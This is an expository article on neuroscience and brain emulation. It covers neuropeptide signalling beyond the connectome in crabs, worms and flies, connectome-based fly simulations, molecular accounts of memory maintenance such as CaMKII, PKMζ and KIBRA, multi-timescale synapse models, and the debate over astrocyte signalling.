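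Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, studied the effect of one neuropeptide on crabs. A type of neuron called LPG normally fires only in time with the pyloric rhythm. When the researchers bathed the ganglion in the neuropeptide, LPG fired in time with both the pyloric and chewing rhythms, alternating short bursts with long ones. The chewing rhythm also began to speed up and slow down the pyloric rhythm at different points in each chew. Both effects vanished when the researchers killed the two LPG neurons. The peptide had therefore given existing neurons and connections a new role within minutes. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the researchers also had to silence or kill another neuron to imitate what happens when the crab releases the peptide itself.

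The artificial unit from the first section shows how the same wiring can give different outputs. Suppose a unit receives a fast rhythm through a weight of 0.8 and a slow rhythm through a weight of 0.5, and has a bias of −0.6. A pulse of size 1 from the fast rhythm gives an output of 0.2, while the same pulse from the slow rhythm gives −0.1, which becomes zero. If a modulator raises the bias to −0.3, pulses from both rhythms produce an output, though neither weight has changed. Real modulators can do more than shift a bias. The peptide changes how LPG's membrane behaves, so the neuron generates long bursts itself.

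In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), Cornelia Bargmann concluded from studies of crustaceans, worms, flies and the vertebrate retina that each wiring map contains several possible circuits, only some of which are active at any time.

### How a neuropeptide reaches its target

A neuron makes neuropeptides by building a long protein and cutting it into shorter pieces with enzymes. It packs the pieces into dense-core vesicles, small packets whose centres look dark under an electron microscope. Calcium triggers the vesicles to release their contents, as it does at a fast synapse, but the release often happens away from synapses. A protein called UNC-31 in worms, and CAPS in other animals, helps with this release.

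The peptide then drifts away and affects only neurons that have a matching receptor. These receptors are metabotropic, so the effect is usually slow.

An electron microscope can show dense-core vesicles, but not which peptide they contain or which other neurons have the receptor for it. A connectome therefore doesn't link the neuron that releases a peptide to the neurons that receive it. It also leaves out much of what determines the strength of an ordinary synapse, such as the types of receptor and ion channel present. Newer methods that swell the tissue and label its proteins could supply some of this information, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

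### The worm's second network

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers know which genes each type of neuron uses. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) used this information to map where peptide signals could travel. They drew a link from one neuron to another if the sender uses the gene for a peptide, the receiver uses the gene for a matching receptor, and branches of both lie in the same nerve bundle. They took the matches from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings, keeping 92 combinations of peptide gene and receptor gene in which the receptor responded to low concentrations of the peptide.

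The resulting peptide network contains 34% of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. The synaptic network has a core of 11 highly connected neurons, while the peptide network's core includes 156, more than half the nervous system. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet the worm dies without them. In the peptide network, they have many incoming and outgoing links.

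Only 5% of the peptide links join neurons that also share a synapse, mainly because peptide links far outnumber synaptic connections. Of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections, 1,522 (about two thirds) join neurons that could also exchange peptides. Peptides can therefore modify much of the wired network as well as bypass it.

The map shows which neurons could exchange peptides, but not when they do so or what effect it has. Some of the inferred signals must travel between neurons that don't touch. For example, only one type of neuron makes the peptide CAPA-1, but neurons in all four layers of the worm's main nerve bundle have its receptor. For most links, however, nobody has checked whether a signal passes.

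### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals directly. They engineered worms so that light could activate any chosen neuron and each neuron's glow showed its calcium level, a sign of its activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head for up to half a second and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

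In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, though the signal could have travelled through several neurons. To see what the wiring alone predicts, Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment using the worm's connectome, with the sign of each synapse estimated from gene expression. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the predictions of response size were poor. Their R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

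Wrong guesses about synapses could explain this result, so the researchers used a computer to adjust the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding connections missing from the connectome. The fit improved but was still poor.

They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31 and so release far less peptide. If peptides carry signals that are not in the connectome, removing them should make the worm behave more like its wiring diagram. The mutants had a smaller proportion of working connections, and their responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly. Peptide signalling therefore explains part of the mismatch, but probably not all of it.

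The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and they responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Across the whole head, the researchers found 53 pairs of neurons in which a signal passed in normal worms but not in mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, so neuropeptides can sometimes act much like fast transmitters. Neuropeptides can also reverse the effect of a synapse. A neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner with glutamate but excites it instead, because it also sends a peptide.

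The 53 pairs are only 4% of the 1,310 working connections. The true share is probably higher, because the test excluded any pair that also communicates through synapses and required strong evidence that the signal was absent in mutants. Other details call for caution. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes had already made them sluggish. The mutation impairs the release of neuromodulators such as dopamine as well as peptides, so it doesn't isolate the effect of peptides. Diffusing signals may also work especially well in an animal this small.

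Peptides could link about a third of all pairs of neurons in the worm, but Randi and colleagues detected signals of any kind in only 6% of the pairs they tested. Most possible peptide links must therefore be inactive, weak, or too slow to appear within 30 seconds of a short pulse. Slow effects may still matter for learning, though neither of the two worm studies tested learning. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe a peptide, FLP-20, whose brief release after a touch makes the worm more alert for a short time. In worms that can't sense touch, longer-term release from the same touch neurons leads to lasting changes in the smell circuits.

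### Predicting a fly's reactions from its wiring

Simulations of the fruit fly give a more favourable picture of what wiring can do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. Each neuron follows the same equation:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

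The neuron's voltage $v$ drifts back toward its resting level $V_{\text{rest}}$, −52 millivolts, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. The input $g$ pushes it away from rest. When another neuron fires, $g$ changes in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, rising if they excite and falling if they inhibit. If $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. The researchers took almost every number from earlier work and left only one free to adjust, the effect of a single synapse.

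They then stimulated the model's taste neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The sugar-sensing neurons activated it and the bitter-sensing ones suppressed it, as in real flies. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, the sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would discourage feeding, and experiments with real flies confirmed this.

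Of 164 predictions that the researchers checked in flies, 91% were correct. That figure is high partly because many of the predictions came from a screen in which most answers were "no". The researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, and only 14 made real flies extend the proboscis. Always predicting "no" in this screen would have been right 87% of the time, but it would have missed all 14 types, whereas the model found 10. Without the screen, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

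One of the model's mistakes also gives evidence about the missing chemistry. The model failed to predict the role of a neuron called Usnea, which real flies need to respond normally to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through peptides. When they reduced an enzyme that Usnea needs to process peptides, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced. The model also made mistakes about inhibitory neurons, because every simulated neuron is silent until stimulated and inhibition often has no activity to suppress.

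Connectomes can also suggest new experiments without a full simulation. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes how researchers noticed eight neurons in a map of the fly's nerve cord that seemed well placed to influence escape. Later experiments showed that activating these neurons makes the main escape neuron easier to excite.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

Researchers can also estimate the properties that a connectome leaves unknown by training a simulated network on a task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons that help the fly detect motion. They fixed the connections and used gradient descent to adjust 734 other numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, until the network could detect movement in videos. The training used no recordings of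 neural activity.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the fly's known motion detectors. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. The model was poor at predicting neurons' preferred directions of motion when random values replaced the trained ones, and it also did badly with only a rough version of the wiring.

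Even together, wiring and training didn't lead to a single answer. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies, but it preferred upward motion in only some trained versions of the model. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The versions that matched real flies performed the task slightly better on average. This is a modern form of Marder's problem with the nine circuits. The fitted numbers may also include the average effects of chemicals that the model leaves out, but they can't show how those effects change with the fly's state.

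### A simulated fly that learns

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, connected a whole nervous system to a simulated body. Their network has 172,433 neurons and uses the parameters from Shiu's model unchanged. The simulated flies walked around obstacles and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. So both the specific wiring and sensory feedback mattered.

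Some of the success came from rules outside the connectome, which the researchers wrote to turn odours into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps. One rule steered the fly using neurons that earlier experiments had linked to approach and avoidance. The results therefore show that the wiring carries useful information about odours to the right neurons, but they are weaker evidence that it produces walking.

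The network did less well on 15 pathways whose roles are known from real flies, passing the test for only seven. In the escape pathway, the signal didn't reach a muscle used for jumping until the researchers added an electrical synapse (a direct channel between two cells), which their connectome does not include. Some other pathways had an effect only when the rest of the network was already slightly active.

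The learning tests revealed a larger problem. Flies learn about smells in a region called the mushroom body, where a given odour normally activates 5 to 10% of the main cells. In the simulation, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and most stayed active after the odour was gone. The number of synapses had poorly predicted their strength. When the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the response became as selective as a real fly's.

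To let the fly learn, the researchers added a rule in which dopamine weakens the synapses leaving these cells, similar to the three-factor rules in the last section. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached. Unless the researchers also reduced the strength of some synapses, training on one odour weakened the response to another just as much, so the fly hadn't learned about that odour in particular. With the reduction, the response to an odour that shared none of the trained odour's input channels changed only 13 to 28% as much. The wiring could support learning, but only after the researchers had added a chemical rule and corrected the strength of some synapses.

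*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead uses the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller that learns to move a simulated body. The controller's performance depends on training as well as wiring, so it can't show what the wiring would do by itself. The table compares the other three fly models.

| Model | What the researchers fitted | What they assumed or added | Learning tested? |
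|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | One number, the effect of a single synapse | Identical neurons, silent at rest, with no peptides or internal states | No |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 734 numbers, by training on motion detection | Neurons of the same type share properties; no neuromodulation | No, training only set the model's numbers |
| Minnick and colleagues | The strength of one class of synapse, to make learning specific | Rules for the senses and legs, and for learning with dopamine | Yes, with the added rule |

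### What this means for emulating a brain

The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of responses across most of a worm's head, while Shiu and colleagues mostly made yes-or-no predictions about two well-understood circuits. The fly models were also tested on fast reactions such as feeding, grooming and seeing motion, where synapses should matter most. Other behaviours depend more on chemistry. When a young fly sheds its old outer layer, a hormone and two other chemical signals coordinate the successive movements. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (2017) mapped this circuit by following those signals, without a synaptic wiring diagram.

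Wiring therefore predicts many fast reactions well, especially when the animal's state stays the same, but it predicts much less about how hunger, arousal or experience change those reactions. Shiu's model, for example, has no internal state, so its output is the same for a hungry fly and a full one unless somebody changes its inputs.

This question matters for whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which works through the same internal causes as the original, from a simulation, which only has to match its behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was absent.

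By this standard, a connectome alone is not enough. An emulation would also need the strengths of synapses, the effects of neuromodulators and the rules for changing connections. But it might not need to reproduce every molecule. Minnick and colleagues got a simulated fly to learn about a particular odour with one simple dopamine rule and one correction to its synapses. If a few such simplifications are enough, emulation will be much easier than the number of chemicals suggests.

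The crab shows why a wiring diagram might not be enough to predict behaviour. Even if each of 30 substances could only be present or absent, there would be more than a billion combinations. Many probably have similar effects, but nobody can tell which from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, and that researchers don't yet know which biological details an emulation needs. They recommend finding out first in worms, young zebrafish and flies, by measuring wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual animals.

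## Is memory kept in synapses alone, or also in the chemistry inside cells?

The wiring maps in the last section leave out the chemistry inside neurons. Whether a copy of a brain would need that chemistry depends on where the brain stores memories. The standard view is that it stores them in the strengths of synapses, and that reactions inside the cell matter because they set those strengths and keep them stable. A minority of researchers think some memories are stored in molecules inside the cell, so even a perfect record of synaptic strengths would miss them.

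### From calcium to new protein

Researchers often study lasting changes through long-term potentiation, or LTP. They send a rapid burst of pulses down some of the axons in a slice of hippocampus, and the synapses that receive the burst stay stronger for hours. The early phase lasts an hour or two and relies on proteins the cell already has, while the late phase depends on the cell making new ones.

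Both phases begin with calcium. The burst opens NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate and admit calcium if the receiving neuron is also active. The calcium attaches to a protein called calmodulin, and the pair switches on an enzyme called CaMKII. Tullis, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII*, argue that CaMKII starts LTP by binding to a part of the NMDA receptor called GluN2B. Neuroscientists had long believed that it did so by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins.

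CaMKII's enzyme activity does matter slightly later, as Rumian, Barker and colleagues (2024) found in *LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII*. In mouse brain slices, a drug that blocks this activity reversed LTP when added one minute after the burst, but had no effect when added after 15 minutes. *The CaMKII D135N mutation blocks kinase activity and reduces GluN2B binding* raises doubts about a mutant protein used in another study that supports the new account, but Tullis and Rumian used different tools.

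Repeated bursts also set off a slower pathway, which *Evolution of memory system‐related genes* describes. As in the striatum, calcium helps raise cyclic AMP, which switches on protein kinase A. Part of this enzyme then moves into the cell's nucleus and attaches phosphate to a protein called CREB. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* explains that CREB binds to particular stretches of DNA and turns nearby genes up or down. The cell then makes new proteins and builds new synaptic connections.

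Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, treats this pathway as central to turning short-term memories into long-term ones. Experiments reviewed in *Cellular Signal Mechanisms of Reward-Related Plasticity in the Hippocampus* support this. A form of CREB that blocks the normal one prevented fruit flies from forming memories, while extra copies of an activating form improved their long-term memory. Mice with less active protein kinase A had weaker late LTP and poorer spatial memory.

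However, a neuron has one nucleus and thousands of synapses, so switching on genes can supply proteins for lasting changes but can't determine which synapses use them. CREB therefore seems to make lasting changes possible, while something at each synapse has to mark where the new proteins should act.

### Memories that outlast their molecules

Cells break down and replace most of a synapse's molecules, including the new proteins, within days or weeks, yet some memories last for decades. To explain this, Francis Crick and John Lisman each proposed in the 1980s that a group of molecules at a synapse could outlast its individual members if the existing members recruited or activated their replacements.

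Lisman's candidate for a molecule that stores memory was CaMKII, an enzyme that can keep itself active by attaching phosphate to itself. Rumian and colleagues' results count against this, since LTP no longer needs the enzyme's activity after 15 minutes. The researchers also cite mice whose CaMKII can't keep itself active this way. These mice learn poorly, but they remember normally what they learn through extra training.

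Another candidate is PKMζ, an enzyme that stays active for as long as it exists because it lacks the part that switches its relatives off. Neurons make more of it after strong stimulation. Early evidence that it maintains memory came from ZIP, a drug designed to block it. In one task, rats on a slowly rotating platform learned to avoid a zone where they received shocks. Injecting ZIP into the hippocampus a day later permanently erased this memory, as *Enhance, delete, incept* recounts. Injecting it into another part of the brain erased a learned aversion to a taste. However, in *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories*, rats given ZIP in the hippocampus lost precise memories of places but still feared a room where they had received shocks.

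In 2013 two teams reported that mice without the PKMζ gene still learned and remembered. Volk, Bachman and colleagues (2013), in *PKM-ζ is not required for hippocampal synaptic plasticity, learning and memory*, found normal LTP and normal performance on several memory tasks. ZIP still reversed LTP in these mice, so it had to be acting on something other than PKMζ. Deleting the gene in adult mice also left LTP intact. *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* takes this as evidence that the mice born without the gene had not simply adapted to its absence as they grew up.

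Later work suggests how ZIP erases memories. According to *Cationic peptides erase memories by removing synaptic AMPA receptors through endophilin-mediated endocytosis*, ZIP's positive charge makes neurons internalize recently added AMPA receptors, the fast glutamate receptors that make a synapse stronger. Bingor, Haham and colleagues (2020), in *Zeta Inhibitory Peptide attenuates learning and memory*, propose that ZIP causes a similar loss of receptors through nitric oxide instead. Either way, the ZIP experiments are weak evidence about PKMζ, but they still support the idea that memories depend on stronger synapses.

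Supporters of PKMζ's role in memory replied that another enzyme takes over when the PKMζ gene is missing. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory*, tested this with short strands of genetic material that stop cells from making new PKMζ. The strands blocked late LTP and long-term spatial memory in normal mice but had no effect in mice without the gene. A drug against a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, disrupted late LTP and memory only in the mice without PKMζ. A general side effect of either treatment would have appeared in both kinds of mice.

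Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, then removed both enzymes from the hippocampus. LTP faded within one or two hours. The mice learned to avoid a shock zone during a training session as well as controls did, but remembered almost nothing the next day. The team also answered the objection about adult mice by showing that PKCι/λ levels had already risen a week after they finished deleting the PKMζ gene in adults.

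### A partner that keeps the enzyme in place

A long-lived supply of PKMζ would strengthen the wrong synapses if it spread through the cell. *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that another protein, KIBRA, holds PKMζ at the right synapses. Variants of the KIBRA gene are associated with differences in people's memory performance.

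The researchers used two unrelated drugs that stop KIBRA and PKMζ from binding. Three hours after a burst of stimulation had strengthened synapses in a brain slice, either drug returned them to roughly their original strength, without affecting synapses that had not received the burst. The researchers tested washing out only one of the drugs, and the extra strength didn't come back. It should have returned if the drug had only hidden it.

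In living mice, each drug erased a day-old memory of a shock zone. Mice given one of the drugs could still learn to avoid a new zone, so it hadn't damaged their ability to learn. The other drug also erased a four-week-old memory, although individual PKMζ molecules last only days. Neither drug affected mice without PKMζ, a control that ZIP had failed. But one drug left fear of a particular room intact even in normal mice, so brains must have at least one other way of maintaining memories.

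Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, explain how the bond could outlast the molecules that form it. A single KIBRA–PKMζ pair eventually separates, and the loose molecules break down quickly. In a cluster of three or more pairs, the remaining molecules could hold the cluster together while new ones replace the lost ones. Predictions from AlphaFold 3, a program that models protein structures, suggest that such clusters can form and that one of the drugs blocks the link between pairs. That drug erased a four-week-old memory in a comparison of five treated mice with five controls. The result fits the proposal, but the team inferred the clusters from models and didn't observe them in the brain.

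In Quanta Magazine's *The molecular bond that helps secure your memories* (2025), an outside scientist said the 2024 study made "a very convincing case" that memory storage needs the interaction between KIBRA and PKMζ. Much of the evidence comes from Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and their collaborators, but other teams have found related effects. In *KIBRA repairs synaptic plasticity and promotes resilience to tauopathy-related memory loss*, for example, a harmful form of the protein tau prevented PKMζ from building up at synapses, and a fragment of KIBRA restored the buildup.

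If this account is right, chemistry maintains the memory, but the information is still stored in which synapses have the clusters and are therefore strong. Someone copying a brain could record the synapses' strengths and leave out PKMζ, as long as the copy had another way to keep those strengths stable.

### One event, and synapses that were active seconds earlier

Other chemical states hold information before any synapse changes. The best example comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Bittner and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single plateau potential, a long rise in voltage that lets calcium into a neuron, can create a place cell. They triggered a plateau potential by injecting current into a neuron as a mouse ran on a treadmill. On later laps, the neuron fired around the place where this had happened. Input from the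 neighbouring entorhinal cortex can trigger plateau potentials naturally.

Neuroscientists call this behavioural timescale plasticity. In traditional Hebbian experiments, the two neurons must fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, often many times. Here a single plateau potential is enough to change synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it, even if those inputs did not make the neuron fire. According to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, a plateau potential by itself changes nothing, but it strengthens inputs that were active just before it, and researchers have reproduced this effect in brain slices.

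If a plateau potential strengthens inputs from the previous two seconds, faster running should produce a wider place field, because the mouse covers more track in that time. The field should reach back 40 centimetres when the mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second, and 80 centimetres when it runs at 40 centimetres per second. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports this relation between speed and width in mice learning a task. Previously silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap, so the process isn't limited to neurons that experimenters inject with current.

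A second plateau potential can move an existing place field. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* attributes this to a rule by which weak synapses get stronger and strong ones get weaker. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model the process with two eligibility traces at each synapse, one for strengthening and one for weakening, which the plateau potential converts into a lasting change. The plateau potential is instructive because its timing determines which place the neuron represents. But *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* notes that the biological mechanism remains unclear, and nobody knows for certain which molecules form the traces.

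For a few seconds, then, a synapse holds information that can't be read from its strength. This makes learning harder to simulate, but it doesn't contradict the synaptic theory of memory, because the lasting result is still a change in strength.

### Could a single cell store a fact?

Animals remember quantities, such as the time between a tone and a puff of air, and use them to decide what to do. The psychologist Randy Gallistel makes the more radical claim that the brain must store such a quantity in a form it can read back, as a computer stores a number. He argues that a synaptic strength is poorly suited to this because it blends the effects of many experiences. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* develops the case using Claude Shannon's measure of information, by which telling apart eight equally likely intervals takes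 three bits. On this view, the task for neuroscience is to find the physical structure that holds those bits.

Many synapses together can store a quantity that no single synapse holds, just as a language model can give the date of a battle although no single weight contains it. This weakens the argument that synapses can't store quantities, but leaves open whether cells also store facts internally. To show that they do, researchers need an experiment that rules out storage in a pattern across synapses.

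The best attempt to answer this question uses a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. After enough pairings, an animal blinks just before the puff. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control when it blinks. They normally fire constantly and hold back the cells that produce the blink, so when they pause, the eye closes. The usual explanation is that the Purkinje cell gets its timing from other cells. As *Flow of Time* describes it, the tone sets off a changing pattern of activity in a huge population of granule cells, which send their signals to the Purkinje cell along parallel fibres. Different granule cells are active at different moments, so the Purkinje cell only has to learn which ones are active at the right moment.

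Johansson and colleagues (2014) bypassed the granule cells. They stimulated the parallel fibres directly instead of playing the tone, and replaced the puff by stimulating the climbing fibre that normally signals it. The parallel fibres' input therefore had no changing pattern that could mark the time. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, Purkinje cells nevertheless learned to pause at the right time for several different intervals, and still did so when the researchers blocked inhibition from nearby neurons. In a follow-up, blocking a metabotropic glutamate receptor called mGluR7 disrupted the response, which suggests that a chain of reactions inside the cell times it.

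This is good evidence that a Purkinje cell can learn an interval of a few hundred milliseconds, but weaker evidence that it normally does so alone. Stimulating many fibres at once is unnatural, and *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists studies as recent as 2023 that support timing by granule cells. Both mechanisms may operate. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, propose a set of reactions that would store the interval inside each of the Purkinje cell's synapses. If they are right, the memory is both chemical and synaptic, but measuring synaptic strength would still not detect it.

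Experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* also challenge the view that memory is kept in synapses alone. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave slugs electric shocks to the tail on two days. Afterwards, the slugs withdrew their siphons for longer when touched. The researchers extracted RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, from the slugs' nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. A day later, these slugs also withdrew their siphons for longer, while slugs injected with RNA from untrained donors did not. The effect required DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that can change how cells use their genes. In a dish, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons more excitable but left motor neurons unchanged.

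The review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic theory. But the slugs had learned only sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness. A substance that makes sensory neurons more excitable could produce that without carrying any specific memory. A better test would train one group of donors to fear one signal and a second group to fear another, then check whether each recipient fears the signal its donor had learned. Until a test like this succeeds, the experiment is better evidence that RNA can change how neurons respond than that it stores what an animal has learned.

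Sceptics of the synaptic theory also cite earlier work, listed in *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*, in which memories in *Aplysia* and in the mammalian hippocampus survived after changes in synaptic strength were lost. This shows that a memory doesn't always depend on those particular changes, but the pattern of connections between neurons, rather than something inside the cells, could still preserve it.

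### Why hidden states help a synapse remember

There is also a mathematical reason to expect synapses to have internal states. A physical synapse can't grow without limit, so new memories gradually overwrite old ones. In the simplest model, each of $N$ synapses is either strong or weak. A new memory assigns each synapse one of these two values at random, and the synapse adopts it with probability $q$. After $t$ further memories, the strength of the original memory relative to the noise from all the others is roughly:

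$$\text{SNR}(t) = q\sqrt{N}\,(1-q)^t$$

The memory is lost when this ratio falls below 1. Increasing $q$ makes new memories stronger but also makes them fade faster, and when $q$ is large, their lifetime grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The longest possible lifetime, about $\sqrt{N}/e$ or $0.37\sqrt{N}$, requires a small $q$, which leaves the memory barely detectable even when new.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, get around this trade-off by giving each synapse several hidden variables. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The other beakers get steadily larger and the tubes between them narrower, so a change spreads down the row ever more slowly. Liquid also flows back, which lets the slow beakers restore the level in the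 first one after later memories have disturbed it. The level $u_k$ in each beaker in the middle of the row follows:

$$C_k\frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1}(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_k(u_{k+1}-u_k)$$

$C_k$ is the size of beaker $k$, and $g_k$ is the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so every extra beaker quadruples the longest timescale. If the brain stored one memory a minute, four beakers would give a timescale of about eight hours and ten would give about four years.

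With these settings, a memory fades in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. A slower power-law fade would let the leftovers of old memories accumulate without limit. If $T$ is the longest timescale, the noise from those leftovers adds a factor of $\ln T$:

$$\text{SNR}(t) \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{t \ln T}}$$

This reaches 1 when $t = N/\ln T$. The longest timescale, $T$, has to grow roughly in proportion to $N$, so the lifetime is about $N/\ln N$. The table applies these formulas to three synapse counts. The first is close to the number on one cortical neuron, and the last is Benna and Fusi's figure for the human brain.

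| Number of synapses | Simple, fast ($q = 0.5$) | Simple, slowest useful $q$ | Multi-timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 6 memories | 37 | 1,100 |
| 100 million | 12 | 3,700 | 5.4 million |
| 100 trillion | 22 | 3.7 million | 3.1 trillion |

With 100 million synapses, a new memory starts at about 5,000 times the noise in the fast simple model, 2.7 times in the slow one and 2,300 times in the multi-timescale one. The hidden states in the multi-timescale model make memories last more than a thousand times as long as in the slow model, while keeping nearly half the initial strength of the fast one. This improvement came from letting fast and slow variables influence each other. An earlier model also had several timescales, but it passed memories from fast states to slow ones. It kept the strong start, but its memory lifetime still grew only with $\sqrt{N}$.

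The largest numbers in the table are upper limits because they assume that every synapse can be read at once, whereas a neuron has access only to its own synapses. When Benna and Fusi tested their synapses in simple networks, the number of retrievable memories grew with the number of neurons rather than the number of synapses. The calculation also assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and performance drops sharply if synaptic strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

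Benna and Fusi point out that the mathematics also allows the hidden variables to lie outside the synapse, in different neurons or in different brain regions that exchange information when the brain replays a memory. A simple synapse would also do well if its strength could take about $\sqrt{N}$ different values, where $N$ is the number of synapses. For 100 million synapses that means 10,000 values, which is easy for a number in a computer but hard for a synapse that contains only tens of CaMKII molecules.

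If brains do use such synapses, two of them could have the same strength but later change in different ways. Benna and Fusi simulated one synapse after a short run of strengthening and another after a long run, and adjusted the runs so that both were equally strong after being weakened. The first stayed weak, but the second soon recovered because its slower variables still reflected the long run. A copy of a brain that recorded only synaptic strengths would miss this difference and become inaccurate as soon as it began to forget or learn.

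## Do astrocytes signal to synapses or only support them?

Most synapses have an astrocyte branch beside them. Wahis and Holt (2021), in *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*, cite a count of up to 90% in mouse cortex. Neuroscientists agree that these branches do maintenance, which includes taking up used neurotransmitter, removing the potassium that builds up when neurons fire, and supplying neurons with fuel. They disagree about whether astrocytes also signal, which would mean responding to particular events by releasing chemicals that change how synapses work. Maintenance is probably permissive, in that learning needs it as it needs oxygen, whereas signals that depend on events could be instructive, helping to determine what is learned.

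### The tripartite synapse

Neuroscientists use the term tripartite synapse for the sending neuron's terminal, the receiving neuron's membrane and the astrocyte branch beside them. The term usually implies that the astrocyte detects what the neurons release and acts on the neurons in response.

Astrocytes don't fire action potentials, so researchers look for signals in their calcium levels. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (Squires and Park, 2025) describes small rises in calcium that stay within a fine branch near one or a few synapses, and large ones that spread through the whole cell, often in many astrocytes at once.

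The large signals usually begin when a transmitter binds to a metabotropic receptor that works through a G-protein called Gq. Gq switches on an enzyme that makes a small messenger, IP3, which opens channels in the cell's internal calcium store. Many of the small, spontaneous signals don't need IP3. Their calcium enters from outside the cell or comes from its mitochondria, the structures that supply its energy.

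Calcium is harder to interpret in astrocytes than in neurons. In a neuron, receptors linked to the G-protein Gq raise calcium, and those linked to another G-protein, Gi, lower it. In an astrocyte, both can raise it, with different effects. Squires and Park report that activating Gq in hippocampal astrocytes while mice learned to fear a place improved their recall soon afterwards, whereas activating Gi impaired recall much later. A rise in calcium is therefore a sign that an astrocyte is active, but isn't enough on its own to predict how the cell will affect its neighbours.

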